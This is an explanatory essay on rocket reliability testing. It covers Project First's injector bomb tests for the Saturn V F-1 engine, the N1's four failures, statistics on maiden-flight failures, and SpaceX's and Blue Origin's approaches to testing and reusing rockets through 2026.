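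Theory was of limited help because the spray, droplets, hot gas and pressure wave all affect one another, and some of these processes are far smaller and faster than others. Basic research on instability had hardly started when work on the F-1 began. Designs that worked in small engines could fail at the F-1's size, just as the xenon problem at Hanford had not appeared in the small reactors. Even three decades later, Oefelein and Yang (1993), in *Comprehensive Review of Liquid-Propellant Combustion Instabilities in F-1 Engines*, considered full-scale test results the best source of information for designers.

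In October 1962 NASA and Rocketdyne began a crash program called Project First. Its engineers needed a way to tell whether an injector was safe. Counting stable firings would have been slow, because by the earlier formula, ruling out a failure rate of one in 100 would have taken 299 in a row, and each design change would have restarted the count.

Engineers deliberately disturbed the combustion by setting off a small bomb, with less than a gram of powder, in the chamber within about a second of the engine reaching full power. The explosion produced a pressure jump about as large as the normal chamber pressure, and instruments recorded how long the resulting waves took to die away. In the final design, the waves had to die away within 45 milliseconds. A single firing with a bomb therefore measured the injector's margin against instability, whereas an ordinary firing without problems showed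 only that the engine had stayed stable that time.

### How engineers sifted the injectors

Project First started with the three most promising injectors, and all three failed. Once the pressure waves began, they continued until the engineers cut off the propellants. Two of the three had baffles, metal dividers that extended about 8 centimeters from the injector plate and separated it into 13 compartments. One of these two had much smaller waves than the other injectors, so the engineers concentrated on that design.

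Changes to the pipes and passages behind the plate made spontaneous instability rarer, but the engine still could not recover from instability triggered by a bomb. Research at Princeton University suggested that burning close to the injector sustained the instability, so the engineers enlarged the fuel holes to make bigger, slower droplets that would burn farther down the chamber. With fuel holes about 4 millimeters wide, the pressure waves had never died away. At about 7 millimeters they lasted 420 milliseconds on average, and at about 9 millimeters they lasted 200.

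The engineers then changed the angle of the fuel jets so that they met farther from the plate. This change and slower fuel cut the average recovery time from 183 milliseconds, in the version chosen in June 1963, to 27. In later tests, the engineers tilted the oxygen jets beside the baffles away from the metal, and recovery times fell from about 60 milliseconds to less than 13. Because baffles made the engine less efficient, the engineers kept trying to do without them, but no flat injector ever recovered from a bomb.

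Some fixes caused new problems. Injectors with larger fuel holes developed slow, irregular surges, which the engineers traced mainly to excess fuel running down the chamber wall as a coolant. They cut the coolant from 10.9 to 4.6 percent of the fuel, which reduced the surges and made the engine more efficient. They reduced but never eliminated a weak vibration they called buzzing, and accepted what remained because it seldom did damage.

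Oefelein and Yang's figures support the usual claim of about 2,000 full-scale tests, but only for Project First, which ran from October 1962 to September 1966. The F-1's whole development took about 3,200. The number of injector designs is less certain. McCutcheon gives 210, which is 14 injector patterns multiplied by 15 baffle designs. Oefelein and Yang's list of tests contains only 32 combinations of pattern, baffle and type of jet. The engineers also varied the size and angle of the holes within a combination, so they tried more than 32 injectors, but they never tested all 210 pairings.

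The tests were also unevenly distributed. Of the 32 combinations, 22 had fewer than ten tests each, while one had 1,307, about two-thirds of the total. The engineers rejected most options quickly and spent most of their effort on the details of one.

Other parts of the engine also needed repeated ground tests. Oxygen pumps exploded in several tests, and each fire destroyed the evidence of its cause. In November 1963 a pump failed without catching fire, and engineers who took it apart found that a blade had broken loose. Rocketdyne had scaled the part up from a smaller pump without allowing for the much higher loads. If the pump had failed in flight, the engineers would probably not have had it to examine.

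All 65 F-1 engines that flew on the 13 Saturn Vs worked. If each engine counts as an independent trial, 65 successes alone would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to 4.5 percent. At that rate, about one launch in five would have lost an engine. Ground tests gave NASA stronger evidence. The version of the injector that Rocketdyne completed in January 1965 ran for 38,798 seconds, the equivalent of 235 full-length firings, without a spontaneous instability. Rocketdyne also fired each of the 98 production engines individually, and 70 of them ran again in groups of five on complete first stages.

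### The Soviet N1

The Soviet Union's Moon rocket, the N1, was about as large as the Saturn V. It failed on all four of its launches, in February and July 1969, June 1971 and November 1972. The Soviet government cancelled the lunar program in May 1974, when a fifth rocket was nearly complete, according to RussianSpaceWeb.

Soviet designers had not mastered very large engines, so they gave the N1's first stage 30 smaller ones, according to Smithsonian Magazine. They never fired all 30 together before the first launch. Amusing Planet's *N1* (2025) reports that the launch site had no stand strong enough to hold the stage, and that schedule pressure discouraged building one. Some of the engines' valves also worked only once, so an engine could not simply be test-fired and then flown. Instead, engineers reportedly fired two engines from each batch of six and installed the other four untested.

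Each N1 launch exposed a different fault. On the first, vibration broke lines in the engine bay and started a fire, and the control system shut down every engine after 69 seconds. On the second, an oxygen pump exploded just after liftoff, and the rocket fell back and wrecked its launch pad. The third rocket rolled out of control because the exhaust from its 30 engines disturbed the airflow in a way its designers had not expected. The fourth flew for 107 seconds and had nearly finished its first-stage burn when a planned shutdown of six engines sent pressure surges through the pipes.

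A ground firing of the whole stage could probably have revealed the vibration, the weak pump and the pressure surges, but it would probably have missed the roll, which depended on air moving past the rocket. Engineers fixed faults between launches, and the last flight was the longest, so the N1 may have been getting more reliable. But the launches were 15 months apart on average, and the government lost patience before anyone could find out how many more launches the rocket needed.

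Ground testing explains only part of the difference between the two rockets. The N1 had no firm mission at first, and its chief designer, Sergei Korolev, made a crewed landing a priority only in July 1963, according to Air & Space Magazine's *Why the Soviets Lost the Moon Race*. Kennedy had committed the United States to a landing two years earlier. *Fighting Each Other* (Siddiqi, 2014) describes shortages, managerial gridlock and a bitter quarrel over propellants between Korolev and Valentin Glushko, the leading Soviet rocket engine designer. Korolev had to build the N1 without Glushko, and he died in 1966. The Soviet project cost 4.5 billion rubles, about $5 billion at the official exchange rate, while Apollo cost about $25 billion. Official rates are a poor guide to what rubles could buy, but the gap was probably large.

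Some of these differences also explain why the ground tests never took place. With more money and an earlier start, the program could have built a test stand and engines that could be fired more than once. The number of engines may also have mattered, although SpaceX has since flown Starship successfully with 33 engines on its first stage. Two rockets are too few to separate these causes. The way the N1s failed is better evidence about ground testing than the two rockets' flight records, because at least two of the four losses began with engine or plumbing faults of the kind NASA looked for on test stands.

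### Whether better design reduced the trials

Research and careful design made F-1 tests more useful, but engineers still had to test each change at full size because they could not reliably calculate its effect. They used the Princeton work to decide where in the chamber to look, and the bombs let them learn more from each firing. Without either, they might have needed far more than 2,000 tests, though nobody can say how many.

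Simulation could replace many flights in testing guidance, because the equations of motion were well known. It could do much less for combustion, where the theory was incomplete. According to Apollo Explorer, Marshall's engineers could simulate a complete three-stage flight electronically, including strong winds or the sudden loss of a second-stage engine. Apollo 6 lost two second-stage engines, and its guidance system still steered it into orbit.

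Apollo therefore moved most of its trials from flight to the ground rather than eliminating them. Matching the 2,000 engine firings of Project First in flight would have taken 400 Saturn V launches, at five engines each. Engineers ran about ten ground tests a week for four years, whereas the first two Saturn Vs flew five months apart. A failed firing might destroy an engine, but a failed flight could destroy a rocket and kill its crew. Ground testing worked less well for faults such as pogo, which appeared only when the whole rocket flew.

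## How often new rockets fail on their first flight

Over the whole space age, slightly under half of newly designed rockets have failed on their first flight. This record is a better guide to what the builder of a new rocket should expect than two cases alone, such as the Saturn V, which worked on its first flight, and the N1, which failed on all four of its flights. The rate depends heavily on who builds the rocket and how much of it is new. Newcomers have failed on about three in four first flights, while experienced American builders have failed on about one in ten early flights of new models, many of which were modified versions of older rockets.

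### New models from experienced builders

Cross and Vesely found 15 failures in 151 first and second flights of new American rocket models between 1980 and 2017. Allowing for chance, they put the underlying failure rate between about 1 in 16 and 1 in 7.

They count a rocket as new if it has, for example, a new engine, a different upper stage or a different arrangement of strap-on boosters. Their list therefore includes 29 versions of the Delta and nine of the Atlas 5, many of which shared most of their parts with rockets that had already flown. The Falcon 9 appears only from its second version, presumably because when the first version flew, SpaceX did not yet have the five successes they required of a builder.

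A rocket with more engines has more parts that can fail, so Cross and Vesely also worked out a failure rate for each kind of part. They applied these rates to a hypothetical two-stage rocket.

| Part | Failures among parts flown | Number on the new rocket | Chance that at least one fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper-stage liquid engines | 3 of 148 | 2 | 4.0% |
| First-stage liquid engines | 2 of 203 | 3 | 2.9% |
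| Separation of the nose cover | 3 of 149 | 1 | 2.0% |
| Separation of the stages | 3 of 220 | 1 | 1.4% |
| Engine steering | 1 of 512 | 7 | 1.4% |
| Electronics and software | 2 of 151 | 1 | 1.3% |
| Solid boosters | 1 of 161 | 2 | 1.2% |

To combine the parts, they multiply the chances of success. For the two groups of liquid engines and the electronics, the calculation is:

0.9598 × 0.9707 × 0.9868 = 0.9194

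These three groups give the rocket an 8.1 percent chance of failing. Adding their separate risks gives 8.3 percent, which is slightly too high because it counts a flight twice if two groups fail. Including the other four groups raises the chance to 13.4 percent. This is above the 10 percent average because the hypothetical rocket has more engines than most. The method assumes that parts fail independently. It also uses data from few failures, so one more failed nose cover would have raised that part's failure rate from 2.0 to 2.7 percent.

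Cross and Vesely's estimates are lower for later flights, at 7.0 percent after one success and 1.3 percent after ten. These estimates fit the formula 13.4 × 1.1 / (1.1 + n), where n is the number of successes so far. Cross and Vesely chose ten flights as the point of maturity because failures in their data looked more or less random after that.

The formula may give too much weight to a single success. Cross and Vesely combined first and second flights because the two had similar failure records. If first flights fail 10 percent of the time and a success halves the risk on the next flight, rockets that failed once would have to fail again more than half the time for second flights to also fail 10 percent of the time overall.

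### New designs since 2010

Seradata, a launch database owned by the space-data company Slingshot, shows a much higher failure rate for new designs. Slingshot published the figures in *ISAR Spectrum maiden failure* after Spectrum, the first rocket from the German company Isar Aerospace, crashed into the sea on 30 March 2025.

| Flight | Failures among new rockets since 2010 | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
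| First | 18 of 40 | 45% |
| Second | 7 of 26 | 27% |
| Third | 1 of 18 | 6% |
| Fourth | 2 of 13 | 15% |
| Fifth | 0 of 12 | 0% |

With only 40 first flights, the underlying failure rate could be from about 30 to 60 percent. The definition of failure is also strict. Seradata's *Satellite & Space Insurance Data* counts a launch as a failure if the rocket destroys or damages any of its payloads or leaves one in the wrong orbit. By that definition, the failures include Spectrum's 30-second flight, which Isar's chief executive called "a great success," and the first Ariane 6 flight, which Payload's *Q1 2025 global orbital launch attempts by country* (2025) calls a partial failure.

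The gap between 10 and 45 percent arises partly because the counts define "new" differently. The Space Review's *First flight facts* excludes rockets directly derived from earlier ones. It lists 29 first flights worldwide between January 1980 and March 2002, of which 14 failed. Experienced companies failed on 33 percent of their first flights and beginners on 73 percent, which is consistent with 6 failures in 18 flights and 8 in 11.

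With modified rockets left out, even experienced builders failed on 33 percent of first flights, about three times the rate in Cross and Vesely's count. The two counts also cover different countries and years, but the definition of a new rocket probably explains most of the difference. Including beginners raises the failure rate to 48 percent.

Seradata's figures since 2010 show the same pattern. Slingshot's table lists 39 of the 40 rockets. If "experienced" again means at least five earlier successes, experienced builders failed on about 4 of 20 first flights and newcomers on 14 of 19. Some cases are debatable, such as rockets from new subsidiaries of state companies, but reclassifying a few would not close the gap.

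The rate was still 45 percent in July 2025, according to Slingshot's *Gilmour Space’s Eris rocket succumbs to the curse of maiden flights*. Eris, an Australian rocket, had just lost engine thrust and crashed near its launch pad. More first flights have failed since then:

- Hanbit-Nano, from South Korea, failed in December 2025. Behind the Black's *South Korean rocket startup Innospace pinpoints the cause of its first launch* reports that its combustion chamber assembly ruptured 33 seconds after liftoff.
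- Ceres-2, from China, failed in January 2026, as Behind the Black's *SpaceX yesterday completed one launch while China had two launch failures* reports.
- Tianlong-3, also from China, failed in April 2026, according to China in Space's *Space Pioneer's Tianlong-3 Fails During Maiden Flight From Jiuquan*. Its builder's smaller Tianlong-2 had worked the first time.

A list of failures can't update the 45 percent, because it leaves out the new rockets that worked.

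### Rockets that never fly again

New rockets appear to improve very quickly in Seradata's later columns. Part of the improvement is real reliability growth, but those columns also leave out some rockets whose builders gave up on them before a second flight.

Of the 18 rockets that failed on their first flight, 13 have a second flight in the table. Of the other five, Spectrum had only just crashed, and four never flew again. One of those four was RS1, built by the American company ABL. *Small Launchers 2025* (Kulu, 2025) reports that ABL had raised more than $500 million and switched to missiles the year after its failed first launch. If all four had flown again and failed, the failure rate for second flights would have been 37 percent instead of 27 percent.

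Of the 13 rockets that failed on their first flight, five also failed on their second, compared with two of the 13 that succeeded on their first. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a first failure often reflects a weak rocket or team as well as a single fault that engineers can fix.

Beginners dropped out in the earlier period too. The Space Review gives them a 57 percent failure rate on second flights. With at most 11 rockets, only 4 failures in 7 flights fits that rate, so four of the 11 had not made a second flight. The Space Review attributes the better results on third flights as much to companies disappearing as to companies learning. For their first eight launches, new rockets as a whole still failed at least twice as often as the average rocket.

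The 6 percent rate on third flights is also uncertain. One failure in 18 is compatible with an underlying rate as high as 24 percent, and fourth flights failed more often. Rockets can also fail after early successes. Vulcan, from the experienced American builder United Launch Alliance, has two successes in Seradata's table but lost 40 satellites on its fifth flight in 2026, according to CBS News' *United Launch Alliance loses Vulcan rocket and 40 Amazon Leo internet satellites*. Engineers had spent the previous nine months working on faulty nozzles in the strap-on boosters. On the fifth flight the boosters appeared to work normally, but the rocket failed while its upper stage was firing.

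### Why predictions before the first flight are too low

Engineers usually estimate a rocket's risk by listing the ways it could fail and combining their probabilities, a method called probabilistic risk assessment. Cross and Vesely found that these estimates have been well below the actual failure rates of early flights. The estimates usually apply to a mature rocket, after engineers have fixed many of the faults found in testing and flight. A first flight can be about ten times as risky as later flights of the same rocket.

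The missing risk includes design errors, poor quality control, installation mistakes and unexpected effects of the environment. Some of these faults affect several parts at once, and engineers miss them because they have tested the complete rocket very little. An analyst can't assign a probability to a fault that nobody has thought of. The fuel line that broke on Apollo 6 had passed its ground tests, so a list of likely failures would have given little warning of it.

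A fault in one system can also cause trouble in another. *Mission Success of U.S. Launch Vehicle Flights from a Propulsion Stage-based Perspective* (Go, Lawrence and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an electronics fault that briefly cuts the power and shuts down an engine.

Cross and Vesely correct for the missing risk by mixing two estimates:

p = (1 − f) × mature estimate + f × early-flight estimate

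Here f is 1 for a rocket with no credit for earlier experience and 0 for a mature one. With a mature estimate of 1 percent, an early-flight estimate of 13.4 percent and an f of 0.5, the combined estimate is 7.2 percent. The early-flight estimate is based on actual failures of earlier rockets, so it includes failures caused by faults that analysts had not foreseen. It could still be too low for a rocket with new technology, which may fail in ways that no earlier rocket has. A faster computer would not solve this problem by itself, because a simulation can leave out the same faults that analysts miss.

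### Whether first flights have become more reliable

The overall failure rate on first flights has hardly changed. *Our rockets always blow up* (Day, 2006) lists the first orbital attempts of 48 rocket families since 1957. Of these, 25 succeeded, two partially succeeded and 21 failed, a failure rate of 44 percent. That is almost the same as Seradata's rate for rockets since 2010, although engineers in the 1950s had very little computing power and no earlier space rockets to learn from.

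Seradata's *Analysis and Data* (2013) reported that 11 of 22 new rockets since 1990 had failed on their first flight, but only 3 of the 10 since 2000, which leaves 8 failures out of 12 in the 1990s. First flights seemed to be improving in 2013, but the two Seradata lists combined show that later results reversed the trend. Seradata doesn't classify builders by experience, so the last two columns are approximate.

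| Year of first flight | All new rockets | Experienced builders | Newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–1999 | 8 of 12 failed | 5 of 8 | 3 of 4 |
| 2000–2009 | 3 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| 2010–2019 | 4 of 16 | 1 of 12 | 3 of 4 |
| 2020–March 2025 | 14 of 23 | 3 of 8 | 11 of 15 |

Much of the rise in the first-flight failure rate after 2020 came from newcomers building a larger share of new rockets. They built a quarter of them in the 2010s and about two-thirds since. If newcomers and other builders had each kept the same failure rate in both periods, equal to their average since 2010, the overall rate would still have risen from about 33 to 55 percent. It actually rose from 25 to 61 percent.

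Experienced builders may have improved since the 1990s, but 3 failures in 8 first flights since 2020 make it hard to be confident. The two lists also use different definitions of a new rocket, as the earlier one includes two later versions of the Ariane 5.

Newcomers' failure rate since 2020 is 73 percent, the same as The Space Review found for 1980 to 2002, even though recent companies had much better simulation software. Simulation may not replace experience with real rockets, or companies may have used better software to save money or launch sooner while accepting the same risk of failure. Some builders, including SpaceX with Starship, deliberately fly early to learn from failures, although Seradata excludes Starship's early flights because they were suborbital. Experienced builders also tend to have more money, better test stands and more parts that have already flown, so experience alone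 doesn't explain their lower failure rate.

The failure rate for all launches, old and new rockets together, has fallen recently. Dinkel and Hark (2017), in *An Assessment of Launch Failures from 1989*, found that 142 of 2,309 launches worldwide had failed, about 1 in 16, and expected the rate to get no better than 1 in 25 by 2030. But Slingshot's *2024 launch failure rate improves despite late losses* (2025) counted 8 failures in 259 launches in 2024, or 1 in 32. In 2025, 8 of 329 launches failed to reach orbit, according to Jonathan's Space Pages, the catalog of the astronomer Jonathan McDowell. This improvement is little evidence that new rockets fail less often, because SpaceX's Falcon rockets, which had already flown hundreds of times, made 134 of the launches in 2024, by Payload's count.

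The causes of failure also limit what better simulation could achieve. Go and colleagues examined 795 American launches between 1980 and 2015 and found 52 in which the rocket seriously malfunctioned. They attributed 35 percent of these to design, including cases where engineers had misunderstood vibration, temperature or airflow. Another 48 percent came from processes such as manufacturing, assembly, inspection, repair and software. A better simulation of the design would not catch a badly assembled part. Both kinds of error occurred at a fairly constant rate throughout the period. Go and colleagues think this is probably because builders kept changing their rockets. However, the percentages cover all flights, and design errors may cause a larger share of failures on first flights, before anyone has had a chance to find them.

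## Reusable rockets: learning by flying

SpaceX, an American company founded by Elon Musk in 2002, tests its rockets mainly by flying them and fixing what fails. It lost its first three rockets and crashed several used boosters before landing one. Blue Origin, founded by Amazon's Jeff Bezos, spent years preparing its large rocket, New Glenn, which reached orbit on its first flight. Although the two companies had different aims and budgets, their records, together with those of the Space Shuttle and newer Chinese rockets, allow a rough comparison between frequent flying and long design work.

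### Falcon 1's three failures

SpaceX's first rocket, the small Falcon 1, failed on its first flight in March 2006 when a fuel leak caused an engine fire. On the second flight, in March 2007, sloshing propellant made the upper stage lose control. On the third, in August 2008, the first stage bumped into the second just after they separated.

The third Falcon 1 flew with a new engine, which kept producing a little thrust for a moment after shutdown. Air pressure masked this thrust in ground tests at sea level, but in the near-vacuum at high altitude it was enough to push the first stage into the second. Ground tests of the fuel line that broke on Apollo 6 had also failed to reproduce the vacuum. Engineers lengthened the pause between shutdown and separation, and the fourth Falcon 1 reached orbit on 28 September 2008, eight weeks after the third failed.

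Musk had started with enough money for about three launches, and later said a fourth failure would have ended the company. With slightly less money, SpaceX's launch record would have stopped at three failures.

### Landing the Falcon 9

The larger Falcon 9 reached orbit on its first flight, in June 2010, but landing its first stage took another five and a half years. SpaceX first tried parachutes, but on the first two flights the stage broke up in the atmosphere before they could open, so engineers decided to slow it with its own engines. They practiced the last part of the descent in 13 short flights of two test vehicles between 2012 and 2014.

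SpaceX also experimented on used stages after real launches. Between September 2013 and February 2015 it steered five stages down to the ocean, and at least three touched the water gently. In January 2015 it tried to land a stage on a floating platform, but the steering fins ran out of hydraulic fluid and the stage hit hard. In April another stage tipped over after a sticking valve slowed the engine's response. In June the next rocket due to attempt a landing broke up on the way to orbit.

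In December 2015 a stage finally landed upright, on land in Florida. IBTimes UK's *SpaceX Starship Catch Brings First Upper-Stage Recovery* calls this the first vertical landing of a first stage after an orbital launch. Blue Origin had landed its smaller New Shepard a month earlier, but that rocket flies to space without reaching orbit.

The number of attempts SpaceX needed to land a Falcon 9 depends on what counts as an attempt. The first successful landing, on the rocket's 20th flight, was the third attempt on a solid surface, the eighth descent under engine power and the tenth attempt at any kind of recovery. Failures continued after that, and SpaceX first landed one on a floating platform in April 2016, on its fifth attempt.

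SpaceX kept these trials cheap by attempting landings on missions that customers were paying for. A first stage finishes its work for the customer a few minutes after liftoff, and other companies let it fall into the sea. A failed landing therefore destroyed only a stage that SpaceX would otherwise have thrown away. The company had to add legs, fins and spare propellant and give up some cargo capacity, but it didn't have to buy another rocket. At the list price of about $60 million per launch, eight flights made only to test landing would have cost nearly half a billion dollars.

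This arrangement also made lengthy analysis before each landing much less necessary. It would not have helped with the ascent, because a failure there destroys the customer's satellite.

SpaceX had landed 532 first stages by 13 November 2025 (Wicho, 2025, *Blue Origin consigue recuperar la primera etapa de su cohete New Glenn*) and more than 600 by August 2026 (*Touchdown! Private Chinese rocket aces landing on 2nd-ever flight*).

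### Starship's prototypes

SpaceX's next rocket, Starship, is a harder project because the company wants to reuse both stages. The first stage, called Super Heavy or the booster, has 33 engines. The upper stage, called the ship, must survive the heat of returning from orbit. SpaceX plans to catch both stages with two mechanical arms on the launch tower, so that neither needs heavy landing legs.

SpaceX worked on the Starship concept from 2012 to 2018 and tested prototypes in Texas from 2019 to 2021, according to Профиль's *SpaceX не выполнила "двойной захват" ускорителя и корабля в 15-м пуске Starship* (2026). Several prototypes burst or exploded during ground tests. Four short hops in 2019 and 2020 rose no higher than about 150 meters.

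Between December 2020 and May 2021, SpaceX flew five full-scale Starships, without boosters, to an altitude of 10 kilometers or more. It lost the first four. The third landed in one piece but exploded about eight minutes later. The fifth, SN15, landed intact, although CBS News reported a small fire at its base. Space Explored's *Starship SN15 stars in SpaceX’s recap video of the launch and landing* counts SN15's flight as the fifth by a full-scale vehicle, which excludes the earlier hops.

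These five flights were about five weeks apart on average. SpaceX could fly this often because it was building several prototypes at once, but this also meant discarding hardware that the latest results had made obsolete. For example, it abandoned the three prototypes that would have come before SN15, since SN15 already included many improvements.

### Fifteen full launches

SpaceX launched the complete Starship 15 times between April 2023 and November 2026. In the table, a ship "finished its climb" if it reached its planned trajectory, and a stage "came down under control" if it made a controlled splashdown or the tower caught it.

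| Version | Flights | Dates | Ships that finished their climb | Ships that came down under control | Boosters that came down under control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1–6 | April 2023 to November 2024 | 4 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Second | 7–11 | January to October 2025 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Third | 12–15 | May to November 2026 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

On Flight 1 several engines failed, the rocket began to spin, and it broke apart about four minutes after liftoff. Its exhaust also badly damaged the launch pad. On Flight 2 all 33 booster engines worked, but SpaceX lost both stages after they separated. The upper stage finished its climb on Flight 3, and both stages made controlled splashdowns on Flight 4. On Flight 5, in October 2024, the launch tower caught the booster on the first attempt.

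Starship first reached orbit on Flight 14, on 28 September 2026. *SpaceX Catches a Starship* (Smith, 2026) describes that flight as the first attempt at orbit. On the earlier flights, SpaceX deliberately aimed just short of orbit so that a ship whose engines failed in space would still fall into the planned stretch of ocean. Scientific American reported that SpaceX first relit a ship's engine in space on Flight 6. On Flight 14, one of the ship's six engines stopped early, but the other five carried it into orbit, where it released 26 satellites for Starlink, SpaceX's internet service.

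On Flight 15 the ship circled the Earth 14 times, and the tower caught it on the first attempt on 14 November 2026. The booster had failed to return the day before. A SpaceX commentator said "early indications" were that a low-fuel alarm had ended the booster's return burn too soon, according to IBTimes Australia's *SpaceX Catches Starship With Chopsticks for First Time After 14 Orbits*. The booster was out of position for a catch, so it diverted offshore, and its safety system destroyed it just above the water. SpaceX was still investigating why fuel had run low.

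Flight 16 had not launched by 4 December 2026. Tesla Mag's *Starship vol 16* (2026) reported on 1 December that it had found no official launch date from SpaceX or the regulator, while *Два Starship, два космодрома и ловля обеих ступеней* (2026) predicted a mid-December launch.

Starship has flown less often than its reputation suggests. Its 15 launches were about three months apart on average, compared with about four months for the first six flights of the Saturn V. The shortest gap was 37 days, between Flights 5 and 6, according to Xataka's *Una red de control aéreo, un aviso a navegantes y unas restricciones*. The two longest gaps, about seven months each, came after Flight 1 damaged the pad and before the first flight of the third version, which used a new pad. In late 2024 a SpaceX manager hoped for as many as 25 launches in 2025, but the company made five.

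### Three ways to count successes

SpaceX called Flight 1 a success because the rocket had cleared the launch pad, which Musk had said beforehand would be enough. By that standard, it succeeded on the first attempt. However, the company's published flight plan had the ship travelling most of the way around the world and coming down near Hawaii. A goal stated beforehand is a poor test of success if the builder can set it far below what the flight is meant to do.

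An outside tally that looks mainly at the climb and the cargo gives 10 successes and 5 failures (Flights 1, 2, 7, 8 and 9). Only Flights 4, 5, 10, 11 and 14 pass a stricter test, which requires both stages to end the flight as SpaceX had planned, by catch or by controlled splashdown. Starship's success rate is therefore 67 percent or 33 percent, depending on whether recovery counts. SpaceX's own standard for Flight 1 would give a higher figure than either.

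Accounts differ less on the better flights. After Flight 10, in August 2025, SpaceX said that "every major objective was met." The Space Review agreed that the flight had gone well but noted that the three before it had missed many or most of their main objectives. When the booster hit the water hard on Flight 13, The Next Web's *Starship came home in one piece* described the result as data rather than a disaster. Spaceflight Now's *Super Heavy-Starship rocket chalks up mostly successful test flight* (2026) assessed the whole flight similarly.

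Calling a failure "data" is fair if engineers use the data to change the design and the next rocket does better, but the label is also convenient for the builder. A test flight can be informative and still show that the rocket isn't ready, so the flight's usefulness and the rocket's readiness should be judged separately.

### Rehearsals for the catches

SpaceX caught both the booster and the ship on the first attempt, after rehearsing each catch. On Flight 4 the booster slowed to a near stop over the Gulf of Mexico beside an imaginary tower, and SpaceX attempted a real catch on the next flight. It rehearsed more with the ship, which made eight controlled splashdowns, on Flights 4, 5, 6 and 10 to 14, before SpaceX tried to catch it.

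Engineers gradually made some of these rehearsals more like a real return. On Flight 10, the ship came down within about three meters of its target. On Flight 11, it made a banking turn that copied the path to the Texas launch site, according to Spaceflight Now's *Starship • Flight 11*. *SpaceX's Starship V3 deploys most advanced Starlink satellites* (Dunn, 2026) reports that the ship landed so softly on Flight 13 that it stayed afloat. SpaceX could then examine the heat shield. Musk wanted to catch the ship on the next flight if the data showed no problems, but SpaceX waited until Starship had reached orbit once.

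A splashdown predicts a catch well because the two are almost identical until the last few seconds. It tests the engines, steering and heat shield, but not the contact between the rocket and the arms. A failure doesn't damage the tower, and the company loses only a stage it had already planned to lose. The catch worked on the first attempt, but, as with the first Moon landing, only after practice had covered nearly all of the steps.

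Rehearsals don't guarantee success. The Falcon 9 had also made gentle ocean splashdowns before it crashed into its floating platform in January 2015. Some of the trials that made the first Starship catch possible were Falcon landings. By the time of that catch, SpaceX had landed more than 300 Falcon stages and probably understood how to land a booster much better than it had in 2015. Payload's *SpaceX Catches Starship Booster In Historic First* contrasts the catch with the many Falcon boosters that exploded while SpaceX was learning to land them.

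The catches are also too few to show that catching is reliable. SpaceX planned five booster catches, on Flights 5, 6, 7, 8 and 15. It made three and called off two before the booster reached the tower. It has caught the ship only once, which is compatible with almost any failure rate. SpaceX also hasn't yet shown that it can inspect and refly a ship quickly and cheaply.

### Redesigns brought failures back

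By the end of 2024, Starship's upper stage had made controlled splashdowns on three flights in a row. SpaceX then introduced a second version with a substantially redesigned upper stage, and lost that stage on each of Flights 7, 8 and 9.

Scientific American linked all three losses to the fuel systems. On Flight 7, vibration several times stronger than in ground tests probably caused a propellant leak. An engine failure destroyed the ship on Flight 8. On Flight 9, the ship finished its climb but lost control because a part that feeds pressurized gas into the main fuel tank failed. *SpaceX's giant Starship Mars rocket nails critical 10th test flight* reports that SpaceX redesigned that part. The ship came down under control on Flights 10 and 11.

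The booster had changed much less, and it did better during the same period. The tower caught the boosters from Flights 7 and 8. SpaceX reused a booster for the first time on Flight 9 but lost it while testing a steeper angle of descent, which put too much force on a fuel tube.

In the third version the problem moved to the booster, which had new engines, larger steering fins and a much wider fuel line, according to Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceX Launches Its Biggest Starship Yet on a Test Flight* (2026). On Flight 12 only 20 of its 33 engines restarted for the return burn, and only one worked for the landing burn. On Flight 13 all 33 restarted for the return burn, but too few worked for the landing. On Flight 14 the booster made a controlled splashdown, although several engines had shut down. The booster improved over these three flights, but on Flight 15 its return burn ended too early again.

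The ship also had new engines in the third version. One of the six failed on each of Flights 12 and 14, but the ship had enough spare capacity to finish its climb on the other five both times. As with the extra fuel channels at Hanford, design margin kept an unexpected fault from ending the trial.

These reversals make it hard to count Starship's 15 flights as trials of one system. Much of what SpaceX learned from the first version carried over, but some of the evidence of reliability did not. A builder that keeps changing the design to improve performance may need more flights than one that freezes it, even if both are equally good at finding faults. Go and colleagues suspected that constant changes had a similar effect on American rockets generally.

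Flying early can also put other people at risk. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, had expected Starship to disrupt air traffic only slightly. After ships exploded on Flights 7 and 8, airliners had to avoid falling debris. *We’re Too Close to the Debris* (Vogell, Philip and Waldron, 2026) reports that one pilot low on fuel declared an emergency and flew 283 passengers through a debris zone.

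The regulator's response can also add to cycle time. After Flight 12, the FAA required SpaceX to investigate the mishap before launching Starship again (Spaceflight Now, *FAA requires SpaceX-led mishap investigation before resumption of Starship launches*, 2026). The FAA closed its review 52 days after the flight (BNN Bloomberg, *U.S. agency closes Starship review ahead of SpaceX’s next test flight*, 2026), and SpaceX first tried to launch Flight 13 three days later. The review may have delayed that launch, but SpaceX also needed the time to correct the fault.

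### New Glenn and the Chinese rockets

Blue Origin announced New Glenn in September 2016 and planned to fly it by 2020. The rocket first flew in January 2025 and reached orbit, but Blue Origin lost the booster on the way down. On the second flight, that November, the booster landed on a ship in the Atlantic. The company's earlier landing experience had been limited to New Shepard, a far smaller rocket (Jacobs, 2025, *Blue Origin lands New Glenn booster for the first time*).

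This record of orbit on the first flight and a landing on the second is much better than Falcon 9's, but it leaves out earlier physical trials. Blue Origin had been landing New Shepard for almost a decade and had tested New Glenn's main engine, the BE-4, on stands since 2017. Two of these engines had flown on each of the first two launches of Vulcan, another company's rocket, in 2024. Blue Origin could also see from Falcon 9 that landing an orbital booster was possible and roughly how to do it.

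An explosion during a ground test in May 2026 then halted New Glenn's progress by damaging its Florida launch site. By November the company was aiming to fly again in January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Blue Origin Targets January 2027 for Next New Glenn Flight, Reuters Reports* (2026). Washenko (2026) also reported slow repairs in *Blue Origin's New Glenn launch delay will continue into 2027*. If Blue Origin meets the January date, the explosion will have stopped flights for about eight months, even though a ground test is usually cheaper than a flight. SpaceX lost seven months after Flight 1, and in both cases the damaged launch site delayed the next trial more than the supply of rockets or ideas did.

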